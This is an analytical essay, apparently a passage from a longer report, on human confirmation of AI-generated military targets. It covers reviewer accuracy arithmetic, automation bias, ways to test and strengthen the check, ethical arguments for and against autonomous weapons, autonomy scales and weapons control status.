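People can also do harm by ignoring a machine. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 and killed all 290 people aboard. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as an airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

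The DASH results concern plans, and a valid plan can still send a bomb to the wrong building. The results also varied between software versions. In the second experiment, one adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%, according to the US Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. A commander therefore can't assume that one system's success applies to another, or to the same system after an update. The supporters and the witnesses can both be right, since better tools reduce false nominations and a better check catches more of the rest.

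### What a check is worth

Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets, 900 true and 100 false. A careful reviewer catches 70% of the false ones and wrongly rejects 5% of the true ones. A hurried reviewer catches 20% and wrongly rejects 1%.

| | False targets approved | True targets approved | False share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Hurried reviewer | 80 | 891 | 8.2% |
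| Careful reviewer | 30 | 855 | 3.4% |

The careful reviewer prevents 50 more wrong strikes than the hurried one but also rejects 36 more true targets. A wrong strike cannot be reversed, but staff can often look again at a true target that a reviewer rejected. If that target is a launcher, it may fire in the meantime.

Overall accuracy hides most of this difference. The careful reviewer decides 925 cases correctly and the hurried one 911, while someone who approved everything would get 900 right. A headquarters that reported only "over 90% correct" could have either reviewer, so it needs separate figures for the share of false nominations caught and the share of true ones rejected.

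Better software can reduce false approvals about as much as a better reviewer can. If an improved version made only 50 false nominations in 1,000, the hurried reviewer would approve 40 false targets and about 940 true ones. The share of approved targets that were false would fall to 4.1%, close to what the careful reviewer achieved with the older version.

Carefully reviewing 1,000 target nominations, at 30 minutes each, takes 500 person-hours, while one-minute reviews take about 17. If all 1,000 arrived in one day, the half-hour reviews would require 63 people working eight-hour shifts without a break, and the one-minute reviews would require two or three.

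That volume is realistic. US forces struck some 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, according to *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, an article from the Canadian think tank CIGI. However, staffs could have reviewed many of those targets long before the war.

Generating more targets also leads to more wrong strikes, even if the human check stays just as accurate. Shereshevsky imagines a staff that used to find 100 lawful targets a year and now has software that generates 50 a day. If 3.4% of approved targets were false and the force attacked them all, wrong strikes would rise from about three a year to about 620. Shereshevsky's own concern is broader: a force that can find so many targets may cause far more destruction even if every target is lawful.

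### Ways to improve the check

No experiment described here tested a complete review procedure in a working headquarters, so most of the evidence for particular remedies is indirect.

A common proposal is for reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the machine's answer. Holbrook's participants did that, and most still changed their minds when the robot disagreed. The first answer is useful only if the headquarters keeps it. A system could lock that answer and send any disagreement to someone else, which would prevent the reviewer from quietly switching and keep the human judgement independent of the machine's label.

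Holbrook and colleagues suggest giving people time to deliberate before the AI's advice appears, and showing the advice only when they ask for it. They cite an experiment in which similar measures reduced overreliance on AI, but the participants were planning healthy meals rather than making military decisions.

Reviewers also need the original evidence, such as the full image and its date, the radio intercept, and the map of what is nearby, because a summary of the machine's reasoning is a poor substitute. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Puscas (2022) warns that dashboards meant to explain an AI system add complexity of their own and can weaken human control. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found that the most effective designs prompt people to verify an answer independently, and that explanations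 can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding.

Authentic evidence can also be out of date. CIGI notes that outdated intelligence probably led to the strike on the school at Minab. An explanation based on the same outdated record would have repeated the mistake. A reviewer therefore has to be able to search outside the file the software assembled and ask for a new picture.

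A second reviewer can greatly reduce the share of false targets among approvals, but only by judging independently. If a second careful reviewer checked the 885 approvals without knowing that a colleague had approved them, 9 false targets and about 812 true ones would remain, and the false share would fall from 3.4% to 1.1%. If the second reviewer knew of the earlier approval and became as lax as the hurried reviewer, the false share would fall only to 2.8%. Either way, the half-hour checks would take another 443 person-hours.

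Some evidence suggests that people defer to colleagues as well as to machines. In the nine-country study, participants changed their answers most often in response to a human analyst whom the instructions described as extensively tested. A headquarters should therefore hide the first reviewer's decision from the second. It should also give the two reviewers different evidence where it can, because two people who read the same outdated record will probably make the same mistake.

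Planted errors are false nominations that supervisors slip into the queue to see whether reviewers catch them. Airport security services similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray scans. The method lets a headquarters measure its catch rate, which it otherwise can't do because many wrongly approved targets never come to light. It may also keep reviewers alert. The finding that constant accuracy makes people less careful supports this, though it does not directly test planted errors.

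A small trial gives only a rough estimate of how many errors a reviewer catches. If a reviewer catches 7 of 10 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate runs from about 35% to 93%. With 70 caught out of 100, it narrows to between 60% and 79%. The planted errors must also resemble real ones, including old records and ordinary vehicles that look like launchers. Supervisors should mix in some targets known to be valid, or reviewers could score perfectly by rejecting everything. Above all, the system must make it impossible for a planted nomination to reach a crew. A force that cannot guarantee this should run the tests only in exercises.

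A minimum review time prevents the fastest approvals, but a reviewer can let the time pass without looking at anything. It is hard to tell from the experiments how long the minimum should be. Participants in the nine-country study changed their answers slightly more often in harder rounds, but those rounds could have both less time and more hidden features, so the effect of time alone is unknown. A fixed minimum would also be impractical for a ship under missile attack.

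Commanders can instead allow more time for checking riskier nominations. If 200 of the 1,000 nominations were near civilians and got 30 minutes each, and the other 800 got five minutes each, the total would be about 167 person-hours. This depends on sorting the nominations correctly, and a school that a database lists as a barracks would go into the five-minute group. Someone therefore needs to check a random sample of that group for the full 30 minutes each.

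Reviewers should train on the system they will use and study examples of its typical mistakes. The West Point results suggest that people can adjust their trust when they know how well a system has been tested, which is another reason to show its test record on the display. Puscas adds that systems that keep learning after delivery need new kinds of training, because operators' understanding of them can go out of date. For such systems, a training certificate from last year would be weak evidence that a reviewer knows how the current version fails.

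None of these measures helps if the reviewer cannot refuse. Experiments on people working alone cannot test this well because no superior is waiting for the answer. Kahn and colleagues accept that procedures that call for too much trust in an algorithm could cause errors even if no reviewer is biased, and they propose team experiments to study this. In the meantime, a force can adopt rules that let reviewers refuse or ask for more time without a superior's permission, and that never treat silence as approval. A commander who wants to overrule a refusal should have to record the reason and any new evidence. Evaluations should not reward reviewers for the number of targets they approve.

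### Signs that a check has become nominal

*Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit that the Danish-led AutoPractices Project prepared with 49 specialists, distinguishes genuine human agency from nominal agency. It defines agency as the capacity to understand and reasonably foresee what a system will do, to deliberate and decide in time, and to act in ways that can affect how the system is used. An investigator can look for evidence of each of these three abilities.

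Reviewers who do not understand the system cannot say what kinds of object it confuses or when its makers last tested it. They may describe a confidence score as the chance that the target is real, although nobody has checked whether the scores match how often the system is right. They also cannot say what would have made them refuse a particular nomination.

The system's logs can show whether reviewers had time to decide and used it. Approving targets without opening the imagery is a bad sign, as is spending as long on a radar in the desert as on a building in a town. If a headquarters says it gave each of 1,000 nominations half an hour but had only 50 person-hours of reviewers on duty, the claim is false, because the average was three minutes at most.

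Reports from Gaza show how hard it is to establish without logs whether a human check catches errors. *Black Box Warfare*, as quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's post, repeats reports that operators took as little as 20 seconds to approve targets from Lavender, an Israeli system that proposes suspected fighters. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions within seconds are probably wrong, and attribute how Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders accepted. A 20-second approval could also be the last step of a much longer review by other people, so investigators need the times for every step.

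A low refusal rate is harder to interpret, because a careful reviewer with excellent software might refuse no more nominations than the hurried reviewer in the example, who refuses 29 of 1,000. A low rate is alarming when planted errors or later investigations show that many false nominations got through. Comparing reviewers' first judgements with their final ones is also useful. If reviewers often disagree with the software at first but nearly always end up agreeing, with no new evidence on file, the software is in effect making the decision.

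If reviewers lack the power to act, the clearest evidence is how others respond to their refusals. Staff may resubmit the same nomination to other reviewers until one approves it, or commanders may routinely overrule refusals without giving a reason. In some systems, the attack goes ahead unless the reviewer objects within a few seconds, so a recorded approval may only mean that nobody answered.

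## The ethical arguments over human confirmation

Error rates can settle only part of the dispute over human confirmation. Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, asks whether machines can choose targets as well as people do, and whether they should have the power to kill even if they can. Christof Heyns, a South African human rights lawyer, had earlier raised the subject at the United Nations as its special rapporteur on unlawful killings. People who want human confirmation only because it prevents mistakes should give it up wherever machines do better alone, but those who think that a machine's choice wrongs the victim will want it whatever the tests show.

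### Dignity

The philosopher Peter Asaro argues that people must decide on every use of lethal force. In outline, Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, reasons as follows:

1. The law of war requires an attacker to weigh the lives at stake, which takes more than sorting people into soldiers and civilians.
2. An officer may hand this judgement only to another responsible person, and must then supervise that person.
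3. A machine is not a responsible person.
4. A person must therefore make an informed and considered decision before each use of lethal force.

Asaro compares the decision to kill with a court's judgment. Defendants have a right to question whether a rule fits their case, and Asaro would reject an automated judge however well it performed. Similarly, Asaro argues that a machine "measurably better" than soldiers at choosing targets would still need human review before it could kill.

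The comparison is weaker in war, where enemy soldiers get no hearing and a commander may attack them for belonging to the enemy's forces, without considering what each has done. The comparison works better for police, who have to justify force against each individual. ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) quotes Heyns's view that using unmanned systems for law enforcement is an "affront to human dignity". Asaro's second premise is also open to challenge. An officer who fires a homing missile has not handed a judgement to the missile, and defenders of autonomous weapons would say the same of an officer who uses one.

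Heyns first argues that an autonomous weapon treats its victim as an object to destroy. Human Rights Watch likewise objects to algorithms that "reduce people to data points". Heyns adds that the victim cannot appeal to the attacker's humanity. He admits that many targets in modern war have no real chance to do so anyway, but he thinks that people need to be able to hope for mercy and that autonomous weapons would take that hope away.

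The argument that an autonomous weapon can't hear a plea for mercy may also condemn much of ordinary warfare, because a gun crew 20 kilometres away can't hear one either. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* offers a test based on conduct instead. The article holds that an attack in a just war respects dignity if it is militarily necessary, distinguishes combatants from non-combatants, does not target non-combatants, and keeps incidental harm to them to a minimum. A weapon would pass if it behaved as a responsible combatant would, but the article leaves open whether any weapon can. Heyns would reply that the test leaves out the point in dispute, which is who or what makes the choice.

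Other versions of the argument depend on what the attacker goes through. Heyns suggests that people may kill in war only while they put themselves at risk, though he accepts that every unmanned system weakens that link. Taken strictly, this would rule out attacks by a drone pilot in Nevada, even one who studies each target for an hour. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) challenges this family of arguments, including the claims that a killer must suffer psychologically and risk sacrifice, and that machines can't comply with the law because they lack understanding and compassion.

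Sharkey (2018) notes in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* that dignity is only one of several reasons people give for a ban. If the dignity argument fails, the others may still succeed.

### Context, surrender and the power to refuse

In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), the former US Army Ranger Ray Ramos makes a more practical argument, based on his own mistake. In August 2009, he was leading a platoon in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, and was twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. One Ranger was wounded by a gunshot, and a ricochet nearly blinded another. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

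Ramos concludes that machines should inform such decisions but not make them. In close combat, he argues, whether someone is a target can depend on their intent. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers use the whole situation to tell which. Software compares its input with patterns it has learned, and Ramos thinks no amount of data or computing power will turn this into judgement. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over the open ocean, where the surroundings are simpler.

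His story also supports the other side, since an experienced leader with several agreeing sources still got it wrong. Ramos himself thinks the outcome might have been different if AI had combined the sensor feeds and pointed out contradictions. His forecast about the limits of software may also prove wrong. Heyns, who also wants a human decision, expects that as machines improve, they will comply with the targeting rules in more and more situations.

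Applying the law often requires interpretation. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, which Asaro defines using the Red Cross's guidance. The act must be likely to cause enough military harm, or to kill or injure protected people or destroy protected objects. It must cause the harm directly, and its purpose must be to support one side against another. Judging that purpose takes interpretation because a camera can show a man digging beside a road but not his reason for digging.

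A person's status can also change after a weapon is launched. According to Savage Minds' *Autonomous Weapons and Killer Robots*, Laurent Gisel of the International Committee of the Red Cross points out that a combatant may surrender or be wounded, or civilians may enter the area. A human reviewer helps only if they see the change and can still stop the attack. An unguided shell poses the same problem, but only for the half-minute it is in the air, whereas an autonomous munition may search for an hour.

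A person who understands the situation can also decline to kill when the law would allow it. Heyns describes two barriers to an attack: it must be lawful, and a human must find it warranted in that particular case. Autonomous weapons remove the second barrier. He recalls the German fighter pilot Franz Stigler, who in December 1943 could have shot down a damaged Allied bomber but instead escorted it to safety.

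Paul Scharre, a writer on autonomous weapons, describes a girl his team of Army Rangers encountered. He believes a robot might have failed to distinguish a child from a target and killed her, according to a New York Times article republished by Pulse. He asks how anyone could write down in advance the difference between "what is legal and what is right".

A force could give its machines stricter rules than the law requires, such as never firing at anyone who looks like a child. That would save some of the people a merciful soldier would spare, but only in situations somebody had foreseen. The discretion that lets a soldier spare a lawful target also lets him murder a prisoner, and the case for machines starts from that fact.

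### Accuracy

The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks that machines could eventually protect civilians better than soldiers do. Arkin, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, argues in these steps:

1. Soldiers make mistakes and commit crimes because of fear, anger, frustration and the wish to stay alive.
2. A machine needs none of these. When it is unsure of a target, it can hold fire and accept the risk of its own destruction.
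3. A machine may also have better sensors and combine more information in the time available.
4. If machines came to obey the law of war better than soldiers do, using them would save civilian lives.
5. There might then be a moral duty to use them.

Heyns gives a fair example of the second step. A frightened soldier who meets an unknown person may shoot at once, but a ground robot could move closer and fire only if the person fired first.

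Arkin adds that people under stress tend to fit new information to what they already believe, which he calls "scenario fulfilment". He gives the example of the crew of USS Vincennes. The drone crew at Uruzgan is another example. According to Geographical Imaginations, the sensor operator there noticed a cold spot on each passenger's chest in the infrared picture, and the pilot thought it was something hidden under their clothes.

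Misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties for which US forces were responsible in Afghanistan, according to CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US military. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. CNA argues that policy should aim to reduce mistaken attacks by whatever means work, instead of concentrating on human control. Its figure counts casualties, not decisions, so it does not measure how often soldiers misidentify people. It is also not evidence that a machine would have done better.

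Asaro replies that a machine better than soldiers at telling civilians from combatants could advise them instead of replacing them. He also argues that remote operators already escape the danger that makes soldiers panic, so there is no need to automate the decision. This second reply is only partly convincing, because the drone crew at Uruzgan misjudged the people they were watching even though they were safe in Nevada.

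*Crimes of Dispassion* objects to the comparison itself, arguing that the moral case for autonomous weapons too often rests on an abstract and idealised picture of them. It also argues that systematic killing without anger can weaken moral restraint, because autonomous weapons dehumanise the people who use them as well as their targets. A machine will never take revenge, but it will also not hesitate to attack a wrongly chosen list of targets.

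Arkin claims less than his critics sometimes suggest. His laboratory had tested a prototype only in simulation, and he expected success "not soon and not easily". He supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards. In a later article, he recommended autonomous weapons only for high-intensity wars between states and for specialised missions such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding a perimeter.

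### Delay

Human confirmation takes time, and in some attacks people die because of the delay. Suppose software reports a rocket launcher, and the report has a 90% chance of being right. A five-minute review would catch 70% of false reports. If the launcher is real, there is a 25% chance that it will fire during those five minutes and kill four soldiers. If the report is false, an attack would kill five civilians.

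On average, the review would save 0.1 × 0.7 × 5 = 0.35 civilian lives and lead to 0.9 × 0.25 × 4 = 0.9 soldiers' deaths. If the building beside the supposed launcher were a school with 40 children inside, and they would die only if the report were false, the review would save 2.8 lives on average and be well worth the delay. This calculation gives a soldier's life and a civilian's life equal weight. Many people think that soldiers should accept extra risk to spare civilians, and counting each civilian life three times would favour the review in both cases.

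This argument doesn't apply to a target that will still be there tomorrow, such as a warehouse. It is also weaker if the person can do the checking beforehand, for instance by closing an area to friendly aircraft before a missile attack begins.

The danger to drone operators in Ukraine is a reason to move them off the battlefield, but not to remove the human decision. One brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a week, according to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, and evacuating a wounded soldier takes one to three days. Ukraine's defence minister wants to take drone operators off the battlefield. In late 2025, armed ground robots held Ukrainian front-line positions for 45 days while soldiers controlled them from safe places, which is good evidence that people can leave the battlefield and still make the decisions.

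Remote control needs a working link, and each operator can handle only a limited number of targets. Arkin thinks combat has already become too fast for people to make sound decisions. Some of that speed comes from the software that forces choose to buy, so speed alone can't justify removing people from the decision. But if a force slows down and its enemy does not, it may lose soldiers as a result.

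### Approving a class of targets

A commander might avoid the delay by deciding in advance what a weapon may attack. Many weapons already work this way. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, an interview with Schneider, Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the office that rewrote the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, describes a radar-seeking missile. A pilot who believes there is an enemy radar ahead fires the missile, which later turns on its seeker, finds a radar and destroys it. Nobody supervises the missile after launch, even though the radar could be on the roof of a school.

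In the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*, Nathan Wood (2026) defends some weapons that nobody can guide or stop after launch. He accepts that people must have meaningful control over weapons but denies that they must exercise it during the attack. He borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules that a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He argues that control over the rules is what matters.

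A commander can limit a weapon before launch. A drone with a five-mile range cannot attack a city fifty miles away, and one carrying a single grenade cannot bring down a tall building. The commander also chooses the place, the time, the target profile and the sensors that must agree before the weapon attacks.

Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that recognises tanks by radar, sound and ground vibration. It can distinguish a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A commander who knows this should keep it away from building sites and farms, or use it at night, when farmers are at home but enemy tanks are still out. If the commander orders every armoured vehicle in one grid square destroyed, the weapon carries out that intention, as a thermostat carries out the wishes of whoever set it.

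If the weapon hits a bulldozer anyway, Wood says that the commander was still in control. He says the same of someone who fires blindly into the air, who controls the gun but uses it criminally. This view of control helps to identify who is responsible. But if reckless shooting counts as meaningful control, we can infer little from control about whether an attack was justified. That then depends mostly on the commander's precautions, and Wood does demand competence and careful limits.

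Wood also assumes that the people using the weapons are trying to obey the law, and he excludes weapons that go on learning in the field. He says that his argument is not necessarily a case for autonomous weapons, because other principles might still forbid them. Dignity could be one of those principles, because a commander could control a weapon without anyone having considered the person it kills.

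Heyns objects to deciding on deaths in advance. Human rights bodies reject laws that impose the death penalty on everyone convicted of a certain crime, because a judge must consider each case. He argues that a person who activates an autonomous weapon similarly decides to kill without knowing the circumstances. Yet he does not ask for deliberation before every shot, which puts him closer to Wood than to Asaro. He says that an operator who sends a weapon to an area without civilians has exercised human control. It is hard to see how this fits with his death penalty comparison, because the soldiers in that area would still die without anyone considering them as individuals.

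*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack about two years earlier near Bakhmut, Ukraine, in which ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers. It was probably the first time such drones had killed people. Their maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said of the chosen area that "we know everything will be dead". Castellanos-Jankiewicz also reports that such machines killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

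If the operators near Bakhmut had good reason to believe that only enemy soldiers were in the field, their decision resembled an order for an artillery barrage. Otherwise, approving the area could not make "everything" in it a lawful target.

Approving a class of targets works best when a sensor can detect the feature that makes its members lawful targets and that feature is unlikely to change before the attack. A military radar that is transmitting usually meets both conditions, although civilians may still be nearby. The class "enemy fighters" does not, because a fighter may surrender before the attack and would then no longer be a lawful target.

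### A machine that errs less without its reviewer

Suppose that, in tests, a munition for hunting rocket launchers hits something other than a launcher in 2% of its attacks when it acts alone, and in 3% when a person must approve each attack.

The force should first find out how the reviewer makes things worse. Rejecting targets at random would leave the rate at 2%, so if the reviewer's decisions are the cause, the reviewer must be rejecting real launchers more often than false ones. Alternatively, launchers may drive away during the review, and the munition hits whatever is there instead. Giving the reviewer more time would help in the first case and do harm in the second.

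The rates also don't show how many attacks took place. The munition alone might make 1,000 attacks and hit 20 wrong targets, a rate of 2%. If the reviewer rejected 400 of those attacks, the other 600 would include 18 wrong targets at a rate of 3%. Review would then produce a higher error rate but two fewer wrong strikes, and it would leave 398 launchers intact. The difference in rates could also be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 2% and 3%, the force would need about 3,800 test attacks with a reviewer and the same number without.

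If the difference is real, both arrangements make 1,000 attacks, and each mistake does equal harm, then the reviewer causes ten more wrong strikes.

Asaro could fairly demand a better design before anyone removed the reviewer. If no design closed the gap in error rates, he would still have to require review and accept the ten extra wrong strikes. He has one argument based on lives lost, because he fears that autonomous weapons would make wars easier to start. If they led to 1,500 attacks instead of 1,000, a 2% error rate without review would produce as many wrong strikes as a 3% rate with it. This argument depends on a political prediction that testing the munition cannot check.

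Heyns considers this situation and holds that fully autonomous weapons should remain forbidden even if they could save many lives. The human decision he argues for mainly protects people whom the force may lawfully kill, such as the launcher's crew, but the ten extra strikes would mostly hit people whom nobody may attack. A farmer in the area might well prefer the munition without the reviewer, and Heyns has to explain why the crew's dignity should outweigh the farmer's safety.

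Arkin would have good reason to remove the reviewer on this mission. By the same reasoning, he would have to demand one wherever the figures were reversed. He would also need to know what the testers counted as an error. If they recorded only hits on the wrong kind of vehicle, the munition could score well while killing crews who had surrendered.

Wood would not use the figures to decide who was in control. Under Wood's argument, a commander who knew about the 2% and chose the place and time carefully could use the munition alone, but would not have to.

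Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend autonomous weapons using just war theory, which does not simply add up harms and benefits. Someone who reasons this way could ask who bears the risk. If all 20 of the munition's mistakes fell on one village of farmers because it misidentified their tractors as launchers, the lower total might not justify using it. Sparrow, in *Robots and respect*, thinks the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics have admitted, but that such targeting is still ethically problematic. He could accept the 2% figure and still object.

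### A missile, a crewed vehicle and a person on foot

The arguments have different force for different targets.

| | Incoming missile | Crewed vehicle | Person on foot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dignity | Does not apply, unless the "missile" is really an aircraft with a crew | Applies to the crew, though the sensors may detect only a vehicle | Applies fully |
| Context and mercy | Little to interpret | The type may be clear, but surrender is hard to detect | Status may depend on behaviour and change within seconds |
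| Accuracy | Favours machines if friendly aircraft stay clear | Depends on how many similar civilian vehicles are nearby | Hardest to establish by testing |
| Delay | Seconds matter | Minutes may matter | Varies from an ambush to a long watch |

There is little disagreement about letting systems fire at missiles without human confirmation. *Hands on the Trigger* (ARI, 2026) notes that Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot can all engage targets without a person firing each shot, and even Asaro is willing to discuss exempting missile defences from a ban. If the 2% and 3% came from a ship's gun, nearly everyone would remove the reviewer, provided that the mistakes did not include shooting down airliners. A system can also be wrong about whether its target has people inside, as when a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado.

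A rule that separates weapons against people from weapons against equipment is hardest to apply to crewed vehicles, because a weapon that destroys a tank will probably kill its crew. Heyns limits his argument to force against human beings, which should include the crew, and Stigler showed mercy to the crew of an aircraft. Anyone who demands confirmation for a soldier on foot but not for a tank needs a reason other than dignity. One possible reason is that sensors recognise tanks more reliably than they recognise human fighters.

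The arguments for human confirmation are strongest when the target is a person on foot. The 2% figure is also least believable in that case, because a test range cannot easily reproduce frightened civilians, police with rifles or wounded men trying to surrender. Ramos would keep the human decision in all close ground combat, whereas Arkin's list of suitable missions includes clearing rooms and countering snipers. Evidence from those missions could narrow the disagreement between Ramos and Arkin about accuracy, but not the disagreement between Arkin and Heyns.

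### What a force owes the person who confirms

Confirmation also affects the person who gives it. Moral injury is lasting distress from having done, or failed to prevent, something that violates one's moral beliefs. Seventeen years after his mistake, Ramos still remembers the panicked radio call and his stomach dropping. He doesn't call this moral injury, but his account shows how long a decision to fire can stay with someone.

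Handing the decision to a machine may not spare people this burden, because somebody still chooses the area, launches the weapon and learns afterwards whom it killed. In *Conscientious Centaurs* (2025), US Navy officer Jonathan Alexander considers the claim that autonomous weapons will shield personnel, but writes instead of the "moral enmeshment" of people who work in teams with them. Heyns thinks that people on the attacking side also lose some of their dignity if they can no longer make moral choices about killing done in their name.

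Requiring operators to confirm targets without giving them a real choice may be worse for them than not requiring confirmation at all. Asaro says that someone who must approve targets quickly, with poor training or too little information, "may be no better than an automaton". Such conditions reduce the operator's responsibility, and Asaro considers it irresponsible to design a system that creates them. The Cipher Brief warns that this can happen in Ukraine, where there may be more targets than an operator can review and fighting may move faster than people can react. The operator then remembers approving a death without having had a chance to prevent it.

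Wood reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite side of the debate. He worries more about some decision-support software than about autonomous weapons, because people who defer to its recommendations become "cogs in a machine" even though they make every final choice. A commander who sends out an autonomous weapon has to think through the whole attack beforehand, whereas an analyst may only respond to what the software proposes. This contrast doesn't always hold, since a commander can activate a weapon carelessly and an analyst can investigate a proposal thoroughly. But it shows why adding an approval button might reduce the human thought behind an attack.

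A force that asks someone to confirm a target owes that person the time, training and evidence to reach a judgement, and the authority to refuse without punishment. It should record what the person could see and how long they had, so that nobody later blames them for something they could not have known. It should also tell them honestly what the strike hit and offer help afterwards, even when the attack was lawful. Sometimes a force cannot provide a real choice, as with a gun that must stop a missile within seconds. It should then record the decision as made by the officer who set the gun's limits and switched it on, and should not require anyone else to press a button to approve each shot.

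## Setting how much the machines may do on a mission

An officer who switches on an automatic gun has decided in advance what it may do without human approval. Commanders make the same kind of decision for every machine in a mixed force, from a robot that only observes to a munition that attacks. They may have to decide again when the machine moves from a desert to a town.

### Ten levels and four functions

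Engineers often describe a machine's autonomy with one number. The best-known scale comes from Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who studied the remote control of undersea vehicles in 1978. A later, shortened version has these ten levels:

1. The computer gives no help.
2. It offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if a person approves.
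6. It gives a person a limited time to object, then acts.
7. It acts and then informs the person.
8. It acts and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts and informs the person only if its program calls for that.
10. It acts and ignores the person.

For attacks, the step from level 5 to level 6 matters most, because at level 6 an attack goes ahead if nobody answers, instead of stopping as it would at level 5.

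The scale covers a single decision, but a military system does several jobs at once. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore set the level of automation separately for four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting.

| System | Gathering | Analysing | Deciding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
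| Remote-controlled gun | Operator watches the video | Operator identifies the target | Operator decides | Motors aim and follow the target |
| Targeting software with a gun crew | Software collects the sensor feeds | Software labels objects | Software suggests, an officer approves | Crew fires |
| Radar-hunting munition | Seeker searches | Software matches the signal to a profile | Munition picks the radar | Munition dives on it |

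The gun and the targeting software are similar in who decides to attack, since a person does so in both cases. But the gun's operator has seen the target, while the officer using the software may have seen only a label and a few images that the software chose. An investigator looking for the cause of a wrong strike would have to start in a different place for each.

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) advised the Pentagon to stop using levels of autonomy. After reviewing many studies, the board found the levels counterproductive because they focus attention on the computer rather than on how it and its operator work together. They also imply that a vehicle stays at one level for a whole mission. In practice, one function may need a person while the machine handles several others, so a system can be at more than one level at once.

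The board wanted designers to replace levels with a record of who does each mental task in each phase of the mission, for the vehicle operator, the section leader and the mission commander. It also wanted them to state what they were giving up. For example, a system that gives very precise results in familiar situations may fail badly in new ones, and an efficient planner may stick to a wrong plan.

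Scales are still used, probably because a number is easy to write into an order or a contract. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026), of the US National Defense University, proposed a new five-level scale, from "assistive" to "high autonomy". They list what people must do at each level and want commanders to adjust the level to the mission and its risk. This meets part of the board's criticism, but the scale still assigns one level to a whole system, so it could not describe a drone that searches freely but needs permission to attack.

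### Limits a commander can set

After setting the four functions, the commander also needs to limit where, for how long and how often the machine may act on its own. The munition that hunts for rocket launchers shows how such limits work and how they can fail.

A limit on target type allows the munition to attack only launchers. The limit is only as reliable as the sensors' ability to tell a launcher from a drilling rig, so the commander may also have to keep the munition away from places with drilling rigs.

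Limits on area and duration reduce the number of things the munition can mistake for a launcher. Suppose it comes across three civilian vehicles per square kilometre each hour and mistakes one in 200 for a launcher. If it searches 10 square kilometres for an hour, it sees 30 civilian vehicles and makes 0.15 false matches on average. Doubling both the area and the time raises these figures to 120 vehicles and 0.6 false matches. A short search also leaves less time for the commander's information to go out of date, and a timer can end the search without a radio link.

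A cap on the number of attacks limits how many times a fault can be repeated, though it doesn't make any single attack more accurate. The cap has to cover the whole group, because 20 munitions with a limit of one attack each can still repeat the same software fault 20 times.

The commander can also forbid an attack when the sensors detect a person or a civilian vehicle within a set distance. This rule doesn't protect people the sensors miss, such as a family indoors. Somebody has to find out beforehand who lives in the area, and the commander may have to choose an hour when few people are around.

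Finally, the order can name events that return a decision to a person. For the munition, these might include:

- two sensors that disagree about what the object is;
- weather outside the range in which testers tried the munition;
- a civilian vehicle that stops near the target;
- many more launchers than the staff expected.

The last of these is an easy check on the base rate. If the staff expected three launchers in the valley and the munition reports 15 in an hour, it is probably mistaking something common for a launcher. Each event also needs a rule for what happens if nobody answers, and before an attack the safe rule is to hold fire.

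### Weapons control status

Air defence units already work under a standing order that limits when they may fire. In US doctrine, this order is called the weapons control status and has three settings.

| Status | When the unit may fire |
|---|---|
| Hold | In self-defence, or on a specific order |
| Tight | At targets it has positively identified as hostile |
| Free | At any target it has not positively identified as friendly |

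A commander can set one status for helicopters and another for drones, and can change either as the situation develops. Ground units use the same three terms. The law of war and the rules of engagement apply under all three.

Units under "tight" and "free" treat an object that nobody can identify differently. The aircraft in the earlier identification example was as likely to be an airliner as an enemy. A unit under "tight" could not fire at it, but the wording of "free" would permit an attack.

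Will Thibeau of the Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank, wants the Pentagon to apply these statuses to autonomous weapons. Thibeau argues in Blaze Media that the status should depend on how hard it is to tell targets from everything else. A weapon that attacks warships in the Taiwan Strait, in a declared conflict zone with little civilian traffic, could operate under "tight" or "free". The same weapon over central Tehran should be under "hold", with a person authorising each attack.

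The proposal has advantages. Officers know the terms, and a named commander sets the status, so people can later ask that commander to justify it. The status can also allow the same weapon more freedom in one place than in another, which a fixed autonomy level cannot.

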